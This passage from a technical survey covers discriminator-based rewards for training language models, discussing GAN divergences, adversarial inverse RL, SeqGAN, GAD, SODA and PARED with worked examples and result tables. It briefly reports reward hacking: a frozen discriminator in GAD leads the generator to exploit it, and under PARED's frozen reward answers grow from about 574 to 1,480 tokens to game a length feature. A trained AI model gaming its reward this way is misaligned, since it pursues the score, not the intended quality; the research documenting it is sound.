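The references contain hallucinations and refusals equally often. But when the discriminator trains only on the generator's current outputs as negatives, it scores a hallucination far above a refusal, simply because the generator has recently stopped hallucinating. Ma and colleagues also train the discriminator on earlier negatives to reduce such swings, and report gains of one to two percentage points on chat benchmarks.

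At the other extreme, a frozen discriminator's negatives always come from the generator as it was before training, $q_0$. If the reward is the logit and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the generator close to $q_0$, the optimal generator is proportional to $q_0\,(p/q_0)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the reference distribution. With $\beta = 0.5$, a generator that started with A in 20% of its answers ends with A in 98%, well above the references' 80%. Without a penalty, it would give only A, because the frozen score for A never falls.

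### Choosing which function of the score to reward

A developer can reward $D$ itself, its logit or some other increasing function. All of them rank outputs in the same order, but they differ in how heavily they weight large and small density ratios. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compare four. Write $r = p/q$ for the density ratio and $m = (p+q)/2$ for the even mixture of the two distributions:

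| Reward | At $r=4$ | At $r=1/4$ | Average reward with an ideal discriminator | Divergence that training reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, $\log r$ | 1.39 | −1.39 | −KL(q‖p) | KL(q‖p) |
| $-\log(1-D)$, or $\log(1+r)$ | 1.61 | 0.22 | log 2 − KL(q‖m) | Jensen–Shannon |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, or $\sqrt{r}$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 − H² | H² (squared Hellinger) |
| $D$, or $r/(1+r)$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 − Δ/4 | KL(p‖m) |

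The logit's average is minus the reverse KL divergence, which averages $\log(q/p)$ over the generator's own outputs. (Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward version, which averages $\log(p/q)$ over the references.) $H^2$ is $1-\sum\sqrt{pq}$. For $D$, a line of algebra gives the average:

$$\sum_x q\,\frac{p}{p+q} = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_x\frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q} = \frac12-\frac{\Delta}{4}$$

$\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. In the example of answers A and B, the average reward is $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2 = 0.32$ and $\Delta$ is 0.72, so the two sides of the equation are equal.

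It is tempting to conclude, as Damani and colleagues do, that rewarding $D$ minimises $\Delta$. That would be true if each update took account of how the ideal discriminator changes with the generator. The derivative of $pq/(p+q)$ with respect to $q$ is $p^2/(p+q)^2$, so each output would have the weight $D^2$. An actual policy-gradient step treats the scores as fixed numbers and gives each output the weight $D$. The divergence whose gradient has that weight is the KL divergence from the references to the mixture:

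$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_x p\log\frac{2p}{p+q}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial q(x)}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = -\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = -D^*(x)$$

If the developer refits the discriminator after each small step, the next step follows the gradient of the same divergence at the new position. This assumes a plain policy gradient, without GRPO's rescaling or a KL penalty. The same calculation gives the rest of the table's last column. For the logit and the square root, the result is the same divergence that appears in the average reward. Rewarding $-\log(1-D)$ is the generator's side of the original GAN game, and the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m). This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues, who show that the value of the game against an ideal discriminator is $-\log 4$ plus twice that divergence.

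The difference between $\Delta$ and KL(p‖m) matters little if the generator can match the references, since both are zero only at $p=q$. Whether the reward is bounded matters more. $D$ barely changes between a density ratio of 10 and one of 1,000 (0.91 and 0.999), whereas the logit rises from 2.3 to 6.9 and falls without limit for outputs that almost never occur among the references. Damani and colleagues chose $D$ because it stays between 0 and 1, which keeps the variance of the updates down. They also needed a score that is never negative, because they multiply it by the result of a correctness check and a negative score would penalise correct answers.

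If the generator cannot match the references, the divergences can disagree about which failure is worse. The independent two-bit generator, for example, can spread its outputs evenly over all four pairs or always write 00:

| Divergence | Even spread | Always 00 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.69 | infinite |
| Reverse KL (logit as reward) | infinite | 0.69 |
| KL(p‖m) ($D$ as reward) | 0.29 | 0.14 |

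Both discriminator rewards favour the generator with valid outputs and no variety. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) count this as an advantage in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They argue that adversarial training may be worthwhile even when developers could maximise a model's likelihood directly, because it leads a model with too little capacity to produce realistic outputs at the expense of diversity.

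### The score when the generator matches the references

When $p=q$, every density ratio is 1, so the ideal discriminator returns one half for every output and its logit is zero. A GRPO group then provides no training signal. A real discriminator's scores will still differ slightly by chance, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. Leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues do, avoids this.

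The finished discriminator also cannot rank answers, because it gives them all a score of one half, including good and bad references alike. A developer who wants a reusable reward, perhaps to train another model, has to build it differently.

### Recovering a reusable reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations of expert behaviour and tries to infer the reward the expert was maximising. It usually works with sequences of states and actions, such as a robot's positions and movements. A complete sequence is called a trajectory; for text, this is a finished answer.

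Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, brought discriminators into this field. GAIL's discriminator classifies single state-action pairs as the expert's or the policy's, and its output guides the policy's training. This training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, which record how often each pair occurs. GAIL does not try to recover the expert's reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call its discriminator unsuitable as a reward because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

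Finn and colleagues solve the problem of the flat score by building the generator's probability into the discriminator. For a complete trajectory $\tau$, they write

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac1Z e^{-c(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{-c(\tau)} + q(\tau)}$$

The network learns only the cost $c$ and the normalising constant $Z$, and the formula takes $q(\tau)$ from the generator. The discriminator is optimal when $e^{-c}/Z$ equals $p$, whatever the generator does. When $p=q$, the output $D$ is still one half everywhere, but the cost is still lower for outputs that are more probable under $p$. In the example with A and B, the reward $-c$ is higher for A than for B by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, whichever negatives are used in training.

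The construction needs a generator whose probabilities are easy to compute, such as an autoregressive language model. It also assumes that demonstrations follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. The method recovers $\log p$ plus a constant, which can be read as the expert's reward only under this second assumption. For the two proofs above, it assigns the geometric one a reward 6.9 lower than the one by induction, as if mathematicians avoided it because it was bad. The score no longer depends on the generator, but it still measures how typical an output is.

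Fu and colleagues implemented this whole-trajectory version and found that it learned very poorly, because its estimates had high variance. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), scores single steps. In AIRL's simplest form, the learned function converges to the advantage of each action under the optimal policy. That is enough for imitation, but the advantage depends on which states actions led to during training, so a policy trained on it in a changed environment can learn the wrong behavior.

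The underlying difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function $\Phi$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. What the policy gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving. But suppose the learned reward attaches the bonus to an action, according to where that action used to lead. If the action now leads elsewhere, the terms no longer cancel and the best policy may change. AIRL therefore learns the reward and this shaping term separately:

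$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

In the discriminator, $e^{f}$ takes the place of $e^{-c}/Z$, and the policy's probability for the action takes the place of $q(\tau)$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic and meets a "decomposability" condition, which allows a sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state to be separated into its parts.
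- The demonstrations come from an optimal policy, in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness.
- Training reaches the optimum.

In simulated control tasks, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. When the environment changed after the reward had been learned, policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward still did well, while GAIL failed to generalise. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) corrects AIRL's theory by identifying cases where decomposability holds but the reward still can't be recovered. It instead proposes the condition $\mathrm{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $|S|$ is the number of states. An environment fails this condition if, for example, it splits into two groups of states with no route between them.

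AIRL's separation of reward and shaping is less useful for text. The state contains every token written so far, so restricting the reward to the state rules out very little. Appending a token also changes the state in the same way everywhere, so unless the model uses tools, there are no new dynamics for the reward to transfer to. It is easier to apply Finn and colleagues' step of subtracting the generator's log-probability from the logit to text, but the variance that Fu and colleagues found with whole trajectories would be a concern for long answers.

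### Preference reward models

A preference reward model can use the same Bradley–Terry loss as Ma and colleagues' discriminator, but their labels differ. The winner of a pair in preference data is the answer a person chose, while in a discriminator's data it is always the reference, even when the generator's answer is clearly better.

With unlimited data and capacity, a preference model's score gap between two answers is the log odds that people choose one over the other. In the example above, the discriminator's gap between A and B is 2.77, but if people are indifferent between them, the preference model's gap is 0. Suppose instead that A makes up 90% of both the references and the generator's outputs, and that people prefer A in 95% of comparisons. The preference model's gap is then $\log 19 = 2.94$ and the discriminator's is 0.

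Preference models and discriminators also respond differently to the choice of training pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly, comparing A and B more often makes the preference model's estimate more precise without changing its target. A discriminator learns the relative frequencies of outputs in its training data, so changing those frequencies changes its target. A preference score can therefore keep its meaning while the generator improves, although a real model may become inaccurate on answers unlike those it trained on. Preference scores also measure something other than correctness, namely what people choose, but people can prefer an answer that no reference contains.

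### Discriminators of limited capacity

All the formulas so far assume a discriminator that can represent any function. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, ask what a discriminator with $n$ parameters can detect. Their question can be illustrated with a generator that has memorised $m$ reference outputs and returns one of them at random. If the reference distribution is rich enough, almost every fresh reference output lies outside the memorised set, so an ideal discriminator would easily tell the generator's outputs from fresh reference outputs. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a sample of $m$ points from it is $\log 2$, the maximum.

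By contrast, no discriminator of the limited size can give the two sets average scores that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ once $m$ exceeds roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds with high probability over the choice of sample. As in an opinion poll, a fixed discriminator's average score over a large random sample is close to its average over the whole distribution. Because $n$ limits the number of meaningfully different discriminators, a large enough sample makes this true of all of them at once. Training the discriminator on more reference outputs does not help, because the limit comes from its capacity.

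For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the figure is about 100 million outputs, and for one with seven billion parameters it is 700 billion. Those are large sets, and the theorem shows only that a generator with so few outputs could pass, not that training would produce one. The result is more worrying for generators that answer prompts, because the memorised items are then pairs of prompt and answer. Suppose the references contain a hundred equally common good answers to each of a million prompts, and the generator always gives the same one of them. The ideal score for that answer is $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.01, but a discriminator can return it only by identifying which of the hundred answers the generator repeats. If the answer's style does not reveal this, the discriminator has to store the repeated answer for all million prompts. Otherwise it will treat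 each one as an ordinary good answer.

A larger discriminator may give scores that don't carry over from the training sample to new outputs. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that a set of discriminators can separate any two distributions if its weighted sums approximate every bounded continuous function, but that its scores are guaranteed to carry over only if the set is small enough. The paper argues that several practical GANs already meet both requirements. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) proposes designing the discriminators for a particular class of generators. If a generator in that class passes the discriminators' test, it must be close to the references in Wasserstein distance, which rules out large gaps in its variety. Applying this to a language model would require a discriminator family matched to everything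 the model can generate, which seems a long way off.

Arora and colleagues remark that if the visual cortex works like a network of moderate size, images that pass a limited discriminator should also look realistic to people, even when the generator has not learned the reference distribution. By the same reasoning, people who read one answer at a time could also easily miss a lack of variety across answers.

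## Discriminators as rewards for imitating text

The main dispute over the first language models trained with a discriminator was about the variety of their text. SeqGAN, an adversarial method by Yu and colleagues, seemed to beat ordinary training on several kinds of text, and a series of similar models followed. But in evaluations that measured variety as well as quality, ordinary training mostly did better. Researchers returned to discriminators once they could start from pretrained models, and since late 2025 they have used them to train small chat models on the answers of much stronger ones.

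### SeqGAN and the scoring of unfinished text

Yu and colleagues value each token by the discriminator's average score over several completions. For token $y_t$ after the text so far, $Y_{1:t-1}$, the formula is

$$Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(Y^n_{1:T})$$

Each $Y^n_{1:T}$ is one of $N$ completed sequences of $T$ tokens. The sequence is already complete at the last token, so that token's value is the discriminator's score.

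Suppose the generator is writing the velocity program and has to name a unit. If it writes "newtons" and four completions score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, that token's value is their mean, 0.6. If the completions after "pounds" score 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the value is 0.2. The update then favours "newtons" at that position, whereas GRPO would give every token of an answer the same advantage. This extra precision requires many more samples. A sequence of 20 tokens has 19 unfinished prefixes, so four completions for each means 76 extra samples, and an answer of a thousand tokens would need almost 4,000.

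Before adversarial training, Yu and colleagues trained the generator by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising the token cross-entropy. They then alternated between training the generator and training the discriminator, and the balance between the two mattered a great deal. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, the discriminator's scores gradually became misleading.

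One test of SeqGAN used a small recurrent network with random weights to generate the reference sequences, which made it possible to calculate how probable each generated sequence was under the reference distribution. The average negative log-probability was 9.04 for maximum likelihood and 8.74 for SeqGAN, where lower is better. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry read 60 short poems, a third of them written by people, and guessed which were human work. They judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% of those from maximum likelihood and 60% of the real ones.

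### Measuring quality and variety together

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a generator would score best on the first of those tests if it wrote the same highly probable sequence every time. They showed how easy this is by changing only the sampling temperature, a number that divides the raw token scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the text safer and less varied, without any training.

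| Generator | Negative log-probability under the reference network |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last row has the best score, and it belongs to a generator that keeps repeating a single sequence.

Caccia and colleagues proposed comparing text generators by plotting quality against variety over a range of temperatures. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in a generated sentence also occur in reference text. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts the same overlap among the generated sentences, so lower values mean more variety. On news sentences, counting sequences of up to five words, a model trained by maximum likelihood and sampled at a temperature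 of 0.8 scored 0.32 for BLEU and 0.41 for Self-BLEU. LeakGAN was worse on both, at 0.27 and 0.51. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 0.27, but their BLEU was only 0.09. Over the full range of temperatures, no text GAN gave a better combination of quality and variety than maximum likelihood, though a related method, cooperative training, equalled it on synthetic data.

The comparison gave the GANs an advantage. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN with improvements from several published ones, and ran 300 trials to tune it, six times as many as for maximum likelihood. The best versions had long pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so adversarial training had probably changed them least. Outputs also became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began.

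Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU is a weak measure of quality. When they adjusted the temperature until the generated text matched the BLEU of real text, the sentences were often incoherent. But maximum likelihood also scored best on measures that use a second language model, and *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019), a separate evaluation with its own measures, ranked it first too.

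These results weaken the argument from exposure bias, at least for the models of the time. If learning only from reference text were the main cause of poor samples, training on the generator's own text should have helped most on long sequences. Caccia and colleagues found no such benefit and concluded that the difficulties of adversarial training did more harm than exposure bias.

ScratchGAN, which did without maximum-likelihood pretraining, was a partial exception. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports slightly better global consistency than maximum likelihood and somewhat worse local consistency, as one would expect from training on a score for the whole output. The differences were small, though, and one measure still suggested that maximum likelihood produced more varied text.

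### What pretrained models changed

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) suspected that earlier discriminators had not been good enough to guide a generator. They used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the generator and RoBERTa, a pretrained model of about the same size that processes text but doesn't generate it, as the discriminator. The discriminator receives a real and a generated answer to the same prompt and gives each a probability of being the real one, with the two probabilities summing to 1. The generated answer's probability is its reward.

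Pretraining alone did not stabilize adversarial training; a SeqGAN with pretrained models diverged. TextGAIL used PPO to limit the size of each update and mixed human-written answers, which received a fixed reward, with the generator's own. The human-written answers began as 30% of the training examples and became rarer over time. Without either measure, training diverged.

The gains depended on whether there was a prompt. Crowd workers compared TextGAIL with a GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on the same data:

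| Task | TextGAIL better | Maximum likelihood better | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| A sentence that uses given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| The last sentence of a story | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Wu and colleagues suggest that a discriminator has more to go on when it can check an answer against its prompt. (So do the crowd workers, which could explain part of the difference.)

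They also had the discriminator from the story task choose between a sensible and a senseless ending for new stories. It chose the sensible one 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the fine-tuned GPT-2, which chose the ending it assigned a higher probability. A discriminator trained from random weights scored 51.2%, close to chance. The original discriminator therefore got its knowledge of stories from pretraining and learned to apply it through adversarial training.

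### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Discriminators have a clearer use in distillation. A developer who wants a small model to learn from a stronger proprietary one usually receives only text, so they can't compare the two models' probabilities token by token. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers, which does not train the small model on its own mistakes.

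Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, fill this gap with Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. They collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The generators were open models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator with an added output layer, which turns the model's state at the last token into one score. Training proceeds as follows:

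1. For one epoch (one pass through the data), fine-tune the generator on GPT-5-Chat's answers and train the discriminator alongside it. This is the warm-up.
2. Let the generator write eight answers to each prompt, and use the discriminator's scores as rewards for GRPO.
3. Pair each of the eight answers with GPT-5-Chat's answer and update the discriminator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for two more epochs.

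The discriminator's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reference as the winner, as in Ma and colleagues' version. If GPT-5-Chat's answer scores 2 and the generator's scores 0.5, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.20$. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. The KL penalty is very weak, with $\beta = 0.001$ compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

The main measure is an LLM judge. GPT-4o writes its own answer to each test prompt and then gives that answer and the generator's a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The score is the generator's mark as a percentage of the two marks together, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives the results on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts and, in brackets, the average over three other sets of instructions:

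| Generator | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 (46.0) | 47.5 (46.2) | 48.9 (47.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 (48.3) | 49.2 (48.3) | 50.8 (50.0) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 (49.5) | 50.6 (49.1) | 52.1 (51.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 (46.6) | 47.6 (47.4) | 48.1 (48.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 (47.6) | 49.7 (48.4) | 50.3 (49.5) |

GPT-5-Chat itself scores 51.7 (49.8). GAD beats supervised fine-tuning in all 20 combinations of generator and test set, by 0.5 to 2.2 points and by 1.5 on average. If GPT-4o's answer gets 8 out of 10, an answer 1.5 points above parity gets about half a mark more. But the scale is narrow, with only 5.9 points between the untrained 3B model and GPT-5-Chat on the LMSYS prompts.

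The measure may be too narrow to support the claim that the 14B model becomes comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. On one of the test sets, the 14B model scored 50.0 before any distillation and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. Since the measure didn't separate the two models before distillation, their similar scores afterwards are little evidence that the 14B model caught up.

Another concern is that GAD's answers were longer than those from supervised fine-tuning in every combination, and longer than GPT-5-Chat's too. For the 14B model on LMSYS prompts, the averages were 439 tokens for GAD, 319 for supervised fine-tuning and 329 for GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, so some of the gain may come from length alone. The extra length is also odd for a model trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat, because length is about the easiest difference a discriminator could learn.

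Human annotators who compared answers from three of the generators also preferred GAD to both the original model and supervised fine-tuning. In almost every comparison, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. So the gain isn't just a result of how GPT-4o judges answers, though annotators can favour longer answers too.

Chi and colleagues also counted the short word sequences that the 14B generator's answers shared with GPT-5-Chat's. Supervised fine-tuning produced more overlap than GAD but lower scores. They interpret this as supervised fine-tuning memorising phrases while GAD learns the teacher's overall style, which fits the fact that the first trains on a token loss and the second on a whole-output score. A simpler explanation could also be that reinforcement learning leaves more of the original model's wording in place.

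Removing parts of the method shows how much the gain depends on the set-up:

| Version | LMSYS | Average of the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B:** supervised fine-tuning | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the generator's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| **Qwen2.5 3B:** supervised fine-tuning | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
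| GAD with the original GAN's cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

With an untrained discriminator, the generator ends up slightly worse than with supervised fine-tuning alone. Replacing the pairwise loss with the older one removes most of the benefit, as does using a larger discriminator for the 3B model. Chi and colleagues attribute several of these failures to an imbalance between the generator and the discriminator, a problem Yu and colleagues also had with SeqGAN.

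The gain also shrinks with a weaker teacher. When the references came from Qwen2.5 14B and the generators were the two Llama models, GAD beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 0.65 points and did worse than it in one of the eight comparisons.

### Distillation without a separate discriminator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, pursue the same gains without the game. Before any training, the small model writes one answer to each prompt. These answers serve as the negatives and never change. After a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of a GPT-5-Chat answer $y^+$ and its own old answer $y^-$ with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a reward model or fresh samples. The loss for a pair is

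$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y^+|x)}{q_w(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y^-|x)}{q_w(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $q_\theta$ is the model in training, $q_w$ is the model after the warm-up, and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of GPT-5-Chat's answer relative to its own old one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the first log-probability rises by 5 and the second falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31.

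This is once more the Bradley–Terry loss with the reference as the winner, and the score is $\beta\log(q_\theta/q_w)$. There is still a discriminator, in other words, but the generator's own probabilities play that part. With $p$ for GPT-5-Chat's distribution and $q_0$ for the original small model's, the ideal solution has the same form as for a frozen discriminator with a KL penalty, except that it starts from $q_w$:

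$$q_\theta \propto q_w\left(\frac{p}{q_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10. In the earlier example, answer A makes up 80% of the references and 20% of the original model's answers. If the warm-up raises A's share of the model's answers to 50%, the ideal solution favours A by odds of $16^{10}$, about a trillion to one. The loss therefore isn't minimized at the teacher's distribution, though Chen and colleagues describe the result as close to it. They train on the pairs for only one epoch, which presumably stops the model far short of those odds.

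SODA nevertheless scores higher than GAD in 14 of the 16 combinations of four generators and the four test sets of Chi and colleagues. It ties in one and loses in one, and its average lead is 0.9 points. Training Qwen2.5 7B with SODA on eight H100 processors takes about 4 hours instead of 40, and peak memory per processor falls from 50.4 to 36.6 gigabytes.

The comparison uses different decoding settings for the two methods, a flaw of the kind Caccia and colleagues described. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from Chi and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 0.8, but they generated SODA's answers with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They also warmed up SODA for three epochs, while GAD had only one. These differences could account for SODA's 0.9-point lead. It is safer to claim that SODA does roughly as well as GAD with a tenth of the compute than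 that it does better.

Their tests of the negatives are more reliable because all the tests use the same code. On LMSYS prompts, the 3B models scored 49.2 (Qwen) and 49.1 (Llama) with their own old answers as negatives. The scores fell to 48.0 and 48.2 with answers from the other family's model, and to 47.7 and 46.9 with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. A model apparently learns more from a contrast with its own old answers than with bad writing in general.

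When Chen and colleagues replaced the old negative answers with new ones after 200 steps, the scores dropped to 47.8 and 47.4, almost back to the level of supervised fine-tuning. They argue that by then the model's answers are no longer clearly worse than GPT-5-Chat's, so the pairs carry less information. GAD, by contrast, seems to need a discriminator that keeps updating, because Chi and colleagues found that a frozen one soon led to reward hacking. The two findings are compatible because GAD's generator keeps sampling new answers and drifts towards whatever the discriminator scores too highly. DPO does not sample during training, so old negatives can't mislead it in this way.

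Chen and colleagues expect the method to weaken for students of about 72 billion parameters or more, whose own answers may rival the teacher's.

### Comparing outputs by a few named features

A discriminator the size of the generator takes a lot of compute and is hard to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a much smaller one in a method called PARED. The method reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from an LLM judge, the answer's length, and the proportions of several topics. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 weights. The reward is $\log D$. Anything the eight numbers leave out can't affect the reward, so mixed units in a program would matter only if the LLM judge had given the program a lower score.

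Despite the title, the references in their experiments come from language models. GPT-5.1 answered prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in one version for adults and another for children. Each audience has its own discriminator, and a single generator serves both. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, in both orders, and the win rates below leave out ties. All rows are for Qwen2.5 3B with 4,000 reference answers:

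| Training | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| PARED without fine-tuning first | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the judge's two marks as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Helpfulness and harmlessness are among PARED's features, but maximising the average of those two marks alone (third row) made the fine-tuned model worse. For this model, then, the discriminator helped by learning how the references combine the features. With Gemma 3 4B, PARED did worse than the average of the marks, at 61.8% against 75.9%. With only 500 references, PARED did better than fine-tuning from either starting point, at about 65% against 57.9%.

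It is less clear that PARED works by imitation. The answers' features moved closer to those of the references when training started from the original Qwen model. Starting from the fine-tuned model gave the best win rates, but the overall distance between the two sets of features grew.

Wiliński and colleagues also compared a frozen discriminator with one that they refitted during training:

| Features (starting from the fine-tuned model) | Frozen | Refitted |
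|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The frozen discriminator's large positive weights on length explain the low figure. Under its reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the references averaged 532. With refitting, the average stayed near 648. Removing length from the features also prevented almost all of the damage, without refitting. Only someone who can read the weights can use that fix, which is the practical reason to choose a discriminator this small.

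### Selecting among samples

A discriminator can also improve a generator's output without further training, by picking the best of several answers. Wiliński and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When their discriminators scored random pairs of one reference and one generated answer, the reference scored higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They then compared the highest-scoring of 16 generated answers with another picked at random from the same 16. The highest-scoring answer won 58.2% of the comparisons that were not ties.

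That is a small gain for 16 samples. The discriminator learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS's, but here it had to rank 16 answers that all came from GPT-OSS and shared the features that identify them as such. Wiliński and colleagues add that the 16 answers were often very similar. Caccia and colleagues had earlier used a text GAN's discriminator in a similar way, keeping only samples that scored above a threshold, and reported that they learned nothing new from it. Wu and colleagues' story endings are an easier case because one option was plainly wrong.

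### Whether the adversarial loop earns its cost

Judges and annotators prefer the answers of small chat models trained against a discriminator to those of models given supervised fine-tuning on the same references, usually by a modest margin. Their ratings combine helpfulness and manner. GAD's answers are longer and overlap less with the teacher's phrasing, which suggests that a good part of the change is in presentation. Ratings of open-ended chat can't separate this from better content, so tasks with checkable answers are needed.

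Training the 14B model with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors, or 480 processor-hours, and needed a careful warm-up and a discriminator of the right size. On present evidence, SODA's recipe is the better first choice for a developer who wants a better-liked small chat model. It performs as well as GAD or slightly better, and although the difference in decoding may account for the whole lead, GAD takes ten times as long to train.

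PARED provides the best evidence for the adversarial method. Its method scored 3.8 points higher than DPO with the same references, starting model and judge. However, the 95% intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2 for PARED and 78.9 to 84.7 for DPO) and don't account for variation between training runs. Refitting PARED's discriminator takes almost no compute, but a 27-billion-parameter judge has to grade every answer for it.

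Co-training seems to help mainly by preventing damage. In PARED it added 28 points when the features included one that the generator could exploit, and about one point when they didn't. Reinforcement learning against a discriminator creates the need for co-training, so a method that never samples against a fixed score can do without it. A fair test would run GAD and SODA from the same warm-up, with the same decoding and answers of similar length, but none of these studies has done that.

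## Whether a discriminator learns correctness or only surface style

To find out what a discriminator has learned, a developer can choose a task with checkable answers, train the generator on the discriminator's score alone, and then count the correct answers with a verifier.

People who run this test may expect either of two outcomes. In the first, the discriminator recognises generated answers by their length, format or choice of words, the generator learns to match those cues, and neither improves further. In the second, the discriminator keeps learning after the generator matches those cues. A cue shared by both sets of answers no longer helps tell them apart, so the discriminator can improve only by finding another difference, and eventually the remaining differences would concern whether the answer is right.

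A small calculation shows how each could happen. Suppose the references are short 90% of the time and correct 95% of the time. The generator's answers are short 30% of the time and correct 60% of the time, and length and correctness are independent in both sets. For a short, correct answer, the density ratio is $(0.9/0.3)\times(0.95/0.6) = 4.75$, so the ideal score is $4.75/5.75 = 0.83$. The table compares the ideal discriminator with one that can detect only length, before and after the generator learns to write short answers 90% of the time:

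| Answer | Ideal, before | Ideal, after | Length only, before | Length only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Short, incorrect | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Long, correct | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Long, incorrect | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

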